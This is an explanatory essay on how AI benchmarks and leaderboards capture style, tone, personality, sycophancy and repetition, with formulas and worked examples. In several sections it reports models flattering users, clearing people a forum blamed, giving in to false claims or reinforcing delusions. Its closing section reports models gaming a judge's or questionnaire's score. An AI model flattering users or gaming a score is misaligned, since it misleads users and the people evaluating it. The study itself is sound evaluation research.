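A response scores 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and nothing else in the response affects the score. Suppose someone asks two models for 15 per cent of 80. One replies "12." The other praises the question, explains percentages under three bold headings and then gives 12. Both score 1. If this happens on every question, the models get the same benchmark result, although users could easily tell them apart in conversation.

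A test like this could not have caught the habit of mentioning goblins that spread through ChatGPT, because an explanation that compared percentages to goblins would still score 1. It would also miss a loss of variety, since 16 identical correct answers score the same as 16 different correct ones.

Testers partly intend this. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it uses flexible ways of extracting answers so that a model doesn't lose points for a valid difference in form. This is sensible, because a correct answer on a chemistry test shouldn't lose points for being curt.

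Style can still affect such scores indirectly. Longer answers probably helped Olmo 3 at mathematics, and a model that stops answering in the required format can fail a test it would otherwise pass. But the score reflects whether the style helped the model give a correct answer, and a reader might still find that answer tiresome.

### What the main indices contain

Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. These are the weights in version 5.0.1:

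| Evaluation | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Success, analysis and presentation in business projects |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Code changes that pass tests and meet a rubric |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific computing tasks that pass tests |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Correct facts (10%) and few invented ones (5%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Computing tasks that pass tests |
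| CritPt | 10% | Correct scientific results |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Correct answers to exam questions |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Completed tasks in simulated office software |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers about long documents that meet set criteria |

Only AA-Briefcase scores presentation separately. A model works through tasks from a simulated business project and submits files, and a judge picks which of two submissions is presented more professionally. Artificial Analysis combines these choices with comparisons of analytical quality and a pass rate on fixed criteria. If the three parts counted equally, presentation would make up about 5 per cent of the index. The presentation score covers finished files such as reports. The model's conversational manner doesn't affect it, because the model never talks to a user during the task.

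Even a large improvement in AA-Briefcase moves the index only slightly. The company subtracts 500 from a model's Elo score and divides the result by 2,000. A gain of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 0.05 on this scale. At a weight of 15 per cent, that adds 0.75 points to the 100-point index.

The judges are also language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only one of them decides each comparison. Using judges from three developers reduces the risk that a judge favours models from its own family, but it does not remove any bias that all three share, such as the preference for bold type and lists that Zhang and colleagues found in earlier judges.

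The research group Epoch AI produces the other widely cited index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, and only one, Lech Mazur Writing, has "writing" in its name. A few others involve written work, including GDPval, which covers professional tasks. Most of the rest test mathematics, science, coding, factual knowledge, puzzles or computer use.

One test in 59 does not mean that writing has a weight of 1.7 per cent, because the index is not a simple average. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. In the standard form of this technique, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is:

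$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply scores rise with capability. If a model's capability is 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 73 per cent with a slope of 0.1. With a slope of 0.01, it is 52 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected of a model 10 points weaker. If strong and weak problem-solvers wrote about equally well, a writing test would have a slope close to zero and barely affect the index.

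Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model can score low even if it is very capable in its own field. It also says the index leaves out benchmarks with Elo-style scores, because each score must fall between 0 and 1. This excludes many tests in which people vote for the answer they prefer.

### What developers report at launch

Announcements of new models give more detail than the indices, but little of it concerns conversation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarises the results OpenAI chose to publish in November, which cover multistep professional work, science, coding and law. OpenAI also said that the larger model, Astra, follows users' templates and the conventions of their fields more closely, and writes cleaner code. These are improvements in the style of slides, spreadsheets and programs.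 The section headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* include professional outputs, web design and code style, but none mentions tone or conversation.

Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers found some responses confusing despite the impressive scores. OpenAI believed some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but admitted the experience could still be better. Outsiders can't easily tell how much those improvements helped without a published measure of clarity.

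A week earlier, Anthropic had reported testers' impressions of Claude Fable 5.2. It gave figures for the model's speed (up to 30 per cent faster) and price, but none for clarity. Academics and a marketing agency made the measurements of Claude's prose described above.

A more capable model doesn't always produce the better document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, points out that the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 still scores higher than Fable 5.2 on AA-Briefcase and on GDPval-AA, where a judge compares finished work. He also prefers Opus 5.5 for editing. The two benchmarks don't isolate style, because they grade analysis as well as presentation, and his preference is one writer's experience.

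### Votes on whole answers

Style directly affects how people vote. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, visitors vote without seeing the models' names. The site had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models by September 2025, according to Contrary Research. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models.

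Users vote on the whole answer, so a model can climb the rankings by solving harder problems or by writing more attractively. The economist Caoui tried to separate some of these influences in a draft paper that treats votes like consumers' choices between products. Improvements in model intelligence accounted for 61 per cent of the average user's estimated gain in welfare, and 71 per cent for coding. The remaining share includes every other source of benefit in the estimate, so it doesn't measure style alone.

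Voters may also reward style over correctness. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. The raters judged answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Style control on the Arena

In August 2024 the site's researchers tried to separate style from the rest of the vote. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The log-odds that model A beats model B become:

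$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

The $\beta$ values are the models' strengths. Each $z_k$ measures how much the two answers differ on feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. LMSYS calculates $z_k$ by dividing the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then rescaling the result so that the features are comparable. A 20-token difference in length therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020, or 0.02).

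The coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. Suppose two models are equally strong, but after rescaling, A's answer is 2 units ahead on length and 1 unit ahead on each of the other features. The log-odds are:

$$2(0.249) + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.572$$

A then wins about 64 per cent of the votes, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Without the layout features it would win 62 per cent, and with only the layout features it would win 52 per cent. Style control subtracts this lead, so the two models get equal ratings.

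The table shows how the correction moved some of the models that LMSYS tested. "Hard prompts" is a category of more demanding requests.

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

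The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell furthest, which suggests that much of their popularity came from long, heavily formatted answers. Both Claude models rose. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its rank across all prompts did not change.

Length has by far the largest coefficient, but layout mattered more for some models. Correcting only for length moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while correcting only for layout moved it to 8th. This is partly because long answers tend to contain more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, evidently because the layout features absorbed some of length's effect.

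The correction also assumes that longer answers win more votes because of their length. The regression estimates a separate strength for each model, so the length coefficient comes largely from variation between votes on the same models. If a model beats the same rival more often when its answer is unusually long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. But working through a problem step by step often makes an answer both longer and more accurate, so some of those wins may be due to accuracy. LMSYS gives this example, calls its analysis observational and says it hopes to run randomised trials.

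### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Automatic tests had already needed a similar correction. AlpacaEval uses a language model instead of human voters to judge answers to simple requests. Lambert recalls that developers used preference training to raise such scores, but their models did not improve as much on the Arena. In April 2024 one paper reported that a model with 7 billion parameters had outperformed versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a result Lambert considers unrealistic as a comparison of general ability.

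Length-controlled AlpacaEval, developed by Dubois and colleagues, adds a length term to a regression that predicts the judge's choices. LMSYS gives the term as:

$$\tanh\left(\frac{\mathrm{length}_A - \mathrm{length}_B}{\sigma(\mathrm{length}_A - \mathrm{length}_B)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. If it is 200 tokens, an answer that is 200 tokens longer gets a value of 0.76, and one 600 tokens longer gets 0.995. Under this formula, then, extra length soon stops making much difference to the judge. A gap of 20 tokens counts the same in short and long answers, unlike in the Arena's version. Setting the term to zero gives the corrected score, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

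Length corrections are still in use. Artificial Analysis reports a length-adjusted score for HealthBench, in which models reply to conversations about health, but leaves it out of its main index.

### Tone and emoji

The Arena later extended style control to the emotional tone of answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds controls for emoji count and sentiment. A Gemini model gives the chatbot's side of each conversation one of five sentiment labels, from very negative to very positive. After this correction, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

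Arena also compared win rates by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. These win rates don't control for differences between the models, so they don't isolate the effect of tone. If the best models of early 2025 tended to give very positive answers, those answers would have won more often even if voters didn't care about tone.

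### Llama 4 Maverick

The experimental Maverick shows how far a developer can take advantage of voters' tastes. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customised "to optimize for human preference". Meta had interpreted the site's policy differently from LMArena.

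LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could read the answers and votes. It also added the downloadable version to the site and changed its policies to prevent similar confusion. In December 2025, it renamed one entry from "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat" to identify the variant more precisely, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

The experimental version's votes were real, and training it to please people did not necessarily make it worse. But a developer who downloaded Llama 4 because of its rank would have got a model with a different conversational style from the one users had voted on.

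### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Other problems can affect the ranking even when the label is accurate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that some companies tested undisclosed variants on the Arena and reported only selected scores. It also finds that makers of proprietary models received more of the site's data than open-model developers, which allowed them to fit their models to the Arena. It further finds that the site retired many models without notifying their developers.

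Selective reporting can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a company tests ten equally strong variants, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points above the variants' true strength. If the site then collects new votes on the chosen variant and ignores the old ones, this advantage should disappear.

An advantage in style would not disappear in the same way. If the ten variants differ in manner, private testing helps the company find the one that voters like best, and that variant will keep its advantage in new votes. This can be ordinary product development, and users may get a model they enjoy more. But it favors companies that can run more tests, and it makes the ranking a poorer guide to ability. Access to past contests can also help, because a company can learn from them what the site's visitors ask and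 which answers they choose.

Retiring models causes a different problem. The Bradley-Terry model can compare two language models that never appeared in the same matchup by using their results against shared opponents. If many of those opponents are retired while the mix of requests changes, the comparison relies increasingly on old votes about different requests.

### Correcting a bias or discarding a benefit

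Whether style control makes a ranking better depends on what someone wants to learn from it. A person choosing a chatbot for everyday questions may want the ordinary ranking, because they will read the answers in the model's own style. Someone comparing two models' knowledge of medicine has more reason to remove the effects of length and bold type, particularly if they plan to reformat the answers.

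If style is part of what makes information valuable, as Lambert argues, fully correcting for it removes a real part of an answer's value from the ranking. A cook, for example, has good reason to vote for numbered steps. But adding 200 tokens to every answer is much easier than making the answers more accurate, so if the extra length wins votes, an uncorrected ranking encourages every developer to add it. The regression gives each feature one coefficient for all conversations, so it removes the effect of useful numbered steps along with the effect of padding.

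The corrected ranking still partly reflects style. Lambert credits Llama 3's success on the Arena to its succinct, clever answers, which are a matter of style. Because the correction adjusts for length and heavy formatting, it still counts the advantage of such answers as part of the model's strength, and may even increase it. The correction also has no feature for flattery, so flattery can still earn votes after style control, just as GPT-4o's flattery went undetected in OpenAI's A/B test.

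Correcting for tone suits some questions better than others. The Arena's instructions to the Gemini model include "mildly critical" in the description of a negative tone. A frank answer that finds serious faults in a business plan could receive that label, and the correction would then rightly compensate for the user's annoyance. But the correction would also remove the advantage of a kind answer to someone recently bereaved, even though kindness is much of what makes that answer good.

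Developers can face the same choice when they decide which version of a model to release. Lambert quotes Alibaba's Qwen team, which found early on that DPO improved results with human raters but lowered benchmark scores. He says Ai2 chose a final checkpoint for Olmo 3 that had higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning over others that did better on chat tests with an LLM judge. Neither set of scores measured whether the chosen model was wittier, kinder or less repetitive, which requires tests built for those qualities.

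## Tests of tone, personality and creativity

The easiest way to test a model's personality directly is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, developed a systematic way to do this and tested it on 18 models. Each prompt gave the model a short biography to adopt, such as that of an animal shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli, and a single statement to rate on a scale, such as "I value cooperation over competition". Because each statement had its own prompt, earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. The researchers recorded the rating with the highest probability as the model's answer, and gave each model two questionnaires 1,250 times with different biographies and wording.

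They then checked whether the answers were consistent. One measure, Cronbach's alpha, compares the variance of the answers to each of $k$ statements, $\sigma_i^2$, with the variance of the total score, $\sigma_T^2$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Suppose two statements are about talkativeness, and the answers to each have a variance of 1. If the answers always rise and fall together, the total has a variance of 4 and alpha is 1. If they are unrelated, the total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0.

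Larger and instruction-tuned models did better on these checks, and models prompted to adopt a trait also showed it in the social media posts they wrote. But much of the variation came from the biographies, so the checks show that a model can portray different people consistently, not that it has a stable personality of its own.

### Self-description and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 instruction-tuned models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks from psychology. These included a card game that measures risk-taking, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the same direction as in people, which is about what chance would produce. Prompting models to be agreeable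 greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on sycophancy.

Post-training nevertheless made the questionnaire answers steadier, with scores on the Big Five traits varying 40 per cent less in tuned models than in base models. A model can therefore learn to describe itself consistently even when that description does little to predict how it will act.

Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions only weakly, with correlations rarely above 0.2. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about the specific behaviour being tested, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty and 0.47 for sycophancy. The best Big Five traits reached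 only 0.07.

In separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell to 0.53 and the one for sycophancy disappeared. The models still described their sycophancy in fairly similar terms, but their behaviour changed. The questionnaire had apparently acted as a prompt and influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict.

Questionnaires designed for people might also ask about the wrong traits. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits such as adding unrequested disclaimers and refusing harmless requests. The models' answers were highly consistent, with alphas of at least 0.93. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions. Noise in the ratings reduced the maximum possible correlation to between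 0.55 and 0.78, so it can't explain a figure this low.

Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, though with only 25 models even that could be due to chance. The correlation for caution was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick scored as slightly less guarded than average based on its answers, but human raters found it much more guarded.

### Testing personality through advice

A test can instead give the model a choice, as Maiya and colleagues did when they let models pick a trait to adopt. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into requests for advice. For example, a statement about seeing things from another person's point of view became dilemmas in which one action follows that principle and another goes against it. Ten people chose the better action in each of 2,262 dilemmas. Models wrote their advice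 freely, and a language model identified which action they had recommended.

On dilemmas where people largely agreed, even some of the leading models among the 25 tested recommended the opposite action in 15 to 20 per cent of cases. When people were evenly divided, a model's 20 answers to the same dilemma still agreed more than 90 per cent of the time on average. Single answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83 per cent of the time, so asking a different chatbot for a second opinion may add little.

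The models' self-descriptions again predicted their behavior poorly. Models often endorsed thinking before acting, then recommended impulsive actions. But the prompt required them to commit to one recommendation, so the results don't show how often they would normally explain both sides.

### Sycophancy in a single reply

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, which tests whether a model protects a user's self-image when criticism would be appropriate. Many of its prompts come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. The top comment blamed the writer, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Eight models of that period cleared the writer, on average, in 42 per cent of the cases where the forum had assigned blame.

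GPT-4o also grades the answers on features such as emotional validation, so ELEPHANT is a rough test of warmth as well. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority view of three human annotators more than 83 per cent of the time.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, applied ELEPHANT to newer models through both each company's API, the connection that programs use, and its ordinary chat website. For three of the four scores, they used posts whose writers the forum's users had blamed. GPT-4o judged whether each answer validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's account of the situation. For the fourth, they gave the model both sides of a conflict in separate conversations and counted the result as sycophantic if the model cleared both people. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic results across all four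 scores.

| Model | Chat website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Most research on sycophancy uses APIs, so it may understate how much sycophancy users of some chatbots encounter. Chat websites often add system prompts and other features, but the experiment couldn't show which mattered. DeepSeek differed from the others mainly because it cleared both sides of a conflict 82.3 per cent of the time through the API but only 43 per cent on the website.

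A high score does not always indicate a fault. Someone who behaved badly may still need some sympathy, and the forum's verdicts reflect only one online community. A model that tells both sides they did nothing wrong may also be lenient with everyone rather than siding with the user. Adding an outsider's account of each conflict would help distinguish the two.

Different tests of sycophancy can rank the same model at opposite extremes. A Gemini model was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly tests agreement with factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

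### Conversations of many turns

A model that handles one message well may still give in to the user over a long conversation. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) therefore applies three of ELEPHANT's labels to every turn, with three language models voting on each label. The AI researcher Sam Paech designed Spiral-Bench specifically for long conversations. Another model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting and excitable user in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects such as conspiracies and grand scientific theories. GPT-5 then grades every reply for behaviours such as pushback, flattery and reinforcement of delusions. In the first results, from summer 2025, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder.

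Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked this method with human graders. They ran 56 conversations, pasting the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand for half of them. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as it did on the website, the opposite of what Klem and Peters found for ChatGPT-5.3. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results. When the team retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed, so a score can become outdated even if the model's name stays the same.

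The two human graders' scores for individual turns correlated at only 0.41, and each grader agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other person. This can happen simply because GPT-5's scores are less noisy than a person's, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5 is right. But the main results were the same with human grades as with GPT-5 grades.

The simulated user also affects the result. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but well with a different set of simulated users. Mowshowitz points out in *AI Craziness Notes* that Spiral-Bench automatically treats a model's claims to be conscious as risky, which is a debatable judgement.

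Tests that use real conversations don't need a simulated user, but they have other limits. Stanford's DelusionEval uses transcripts from only 18 people. In its tests, GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour, and discouraged violence less often, when given more of the earlier conversation. Its developers warn that a good score does not show a model is clinically safe. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes another safeguard, in which experts rate the scenarios, the simulated conversations and the judge's verdicts.

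### Language models as judges of writing

Paech also runs EQ-Bench's Creative Writing test. In its 2025 version, models write pieces for 32 prompts. A Claude model first grades the pieces against a rubric, then compares them in pairs to produce an Elo ranking. *WritingBench*, by Wu and colleagues (2025), covers practical writing as well as fiction. A language model writes five criteria for each request, and a judge scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion. Tailored criteria are useful because a funny wedding speech and a grant application need different qualities. But a story may score well on a rubric by visibly including every required element, even if a good editor would cut some of them.

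Language models used as judges have sometimes disagreed sharply with expert readers. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty and colleagues had experienced writers apply 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to 48 stories. Stories by professional authors passed far more tests than stories by language models. When language models applied the tests, none agreed with the experts better than chance. Those models are now old, so this result doesn't show how well current ones judge fiction.

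Contreras provides newer evidence, though from everyday requests and ordinary readers. For boldness, which included originality and strong opinions, ratings by three 2026 models had a correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings. The models were much more sensitive to length than people were. Their verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's.

Judges may also rate prose like their own more highly, because they and the models they rate were trained towards similar ideas of a good answer. Contreras never let a judge rate models from its own company, but this can't remove a bias that all the judges share. For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with a request), models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for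 length and formatting. The pattern might be due to chance, but it suggests that a developer who checks one model's assessment against another's could miss what readers think.

### Variety and repeated phrases

Judging stories one at a time, however reliably, can't show whether a model keeps writing the same one. Embedding distance and the Vendi score measure this from the numerical similarity between answers, while *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts answers that a user would find usefully different. Each of its 1,100 prompts, such as a request for a riddle, has many good answers. A model answers each prompt ten times, and a classifier groups answers that offer the user much the same thing. Two stories with the same plot count as one answer even if the characters have different names.

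A second score also considers quality. It assumes that after each answer, the user asks for another with probability $p$, set at 0.8. If answer $i$ has quality $u_i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, the score for $k$ answers is:

$$U_k = \frac{1-p}{1-p^k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Three different answers of quality 8 score 8. If the second repeats the first, the score falls to 5.4.

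In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.8 distinct answers out of ten and GPT-4o gave 2.9. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.7 but scored only 2.8 on the combined measure, because many of its answers were weak. These models are now old, but repeating the test can show whether newer ones have improved.

In a related test, three leading models gave answers almost as varied as people's when the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one. The human answers came from eight of the researchers, all at the same institution, so a broader group would probably have varied more.

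The classifier matched human judgement on only 79 per cent of test pairs. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that if a new measure of variety agrees with the classifier, it may only be matching another model's judgement, not people's. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much variety users want. Someone asking for the best car to buy, for example, may prefer a consistent recommendation.

Counting overused phrases can detect some of the repetition that *NoveltyBench* does not measure, such as a model's favourite character name. Paech and colleagues define "slop" as wording that is far more common in models' writing than in people's. Mozo Quesada and colleagues list the categories as character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers such as "profoundly", and set patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". Comparing how often a model uses each phrase with how often people use it produces a profile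 of that model. The result depends heavily on the human texts chosen, as Mahapatra's study of 24 features showed, and a list compiled for last year's models may not include the phrases that this year's models overuse.

Shaib and colleagues define slop more broadly, with seven features grouped under three themes. They found that language models could not reliably detect it, so asking a model to look for slop is not interchangeable with counting words.

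### Recognising a model by its prose

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Much of the evidence was in word choice. But the texts remained identifiable after another model had paraphrased, translated or summarised them, so some of the difference must lie in their content. Jang and colleagues instead used the order of parts of speech to trace a student model to its teacher.

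A classifier like this could test whether character training has given a model a recognisable style, or whether a new version still writes like the old one. It can't show whether readers like that style, since even a repeated catchphrase would make a model easy to recognise. The classifier may also need retraining when a developer updates one of the models, because it learns the habits of particular versions.

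### Two models with equal accuracy

Suppose a publisher is choosing between two models, Alder and Birch, that each solve 82 per cent of a set of problems. The publisher gives each model 200 ordinary writing requests and counts phrases from a list of clichés. It also collects ten answers from each model to each of 50 creative prompts. Finally, a simulated user insists on a wrong answer to each of 100 factual questions that both models answer correctly.

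| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on problems | 82% | 82% |
| Average length of a writing answer | 140 words | 420 words |
| Listed clichés in 200 answers | 6 | 63 |
| Listed clichés per 10,000 words | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers | 3 | 6 |
| Agreement with a false claim | 12% | 31% |

Birch uses more than ten times as many clichés, but its answers are three times as long, so its rate per word is 3.5 times as high. The total matters because a reader has to get through the whole answer, but only the rate separates word choice from length.

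The gap in agreement is 19 percentage points. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so Birch probably gives in more often, though the size of the difference is uncertain. A different simulated user could change both figures.

Alder looks better for checking facts in a manuscript, while Birch might be more useful for suggesting titles, if an editor finds its six ideas good. Averaging these measures would hide this trade-off. The publisher should also run the test with the interface and system prompt its staff will use.

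### When a test becomes a training target

Once developers train a model on a score, the score can rise without any improvement in the quality it was meant to measure. For example, Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that when overused names are banned, other names can become common. They therefore measure repetition separately for names that were already common and names that became common later. Suppose that 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 80 all have different names. The chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name is 3.8 per cent. After a ban on Elara, 15 characters are called Hemlock and the rest all have different names. A test that counts only Elara would now show no repetition, but the chance of a match is still 2.1 per cent. The researchers put the ban in the prompt, but training a model against a fixed list could have the same effect.

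A model can also pick up a judge's preferences as habits. Damani and colleagues' model, for example, developed an ominous tone when its only reward came from a language model's verdicts. A model trained on personality questionnaires could instead learn to give the right answers about itself without changing its behavior.

A model that criticises everyone could score well on ELEPHANT's posts from people who were at fault. Developers can guard against this by also testing models on posts from people who did nothing wrong. They can also keep some prompts out of training and use a different judge for the final test.

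In the invented comparison, Birch's developer might train it until it agreed with only 5 per cent of false claims. But if the share of users' correct objections that it accepted also fell, from 95 to 60 per cent, much of the apparent improvement would come from Birch becoming more stubborn.
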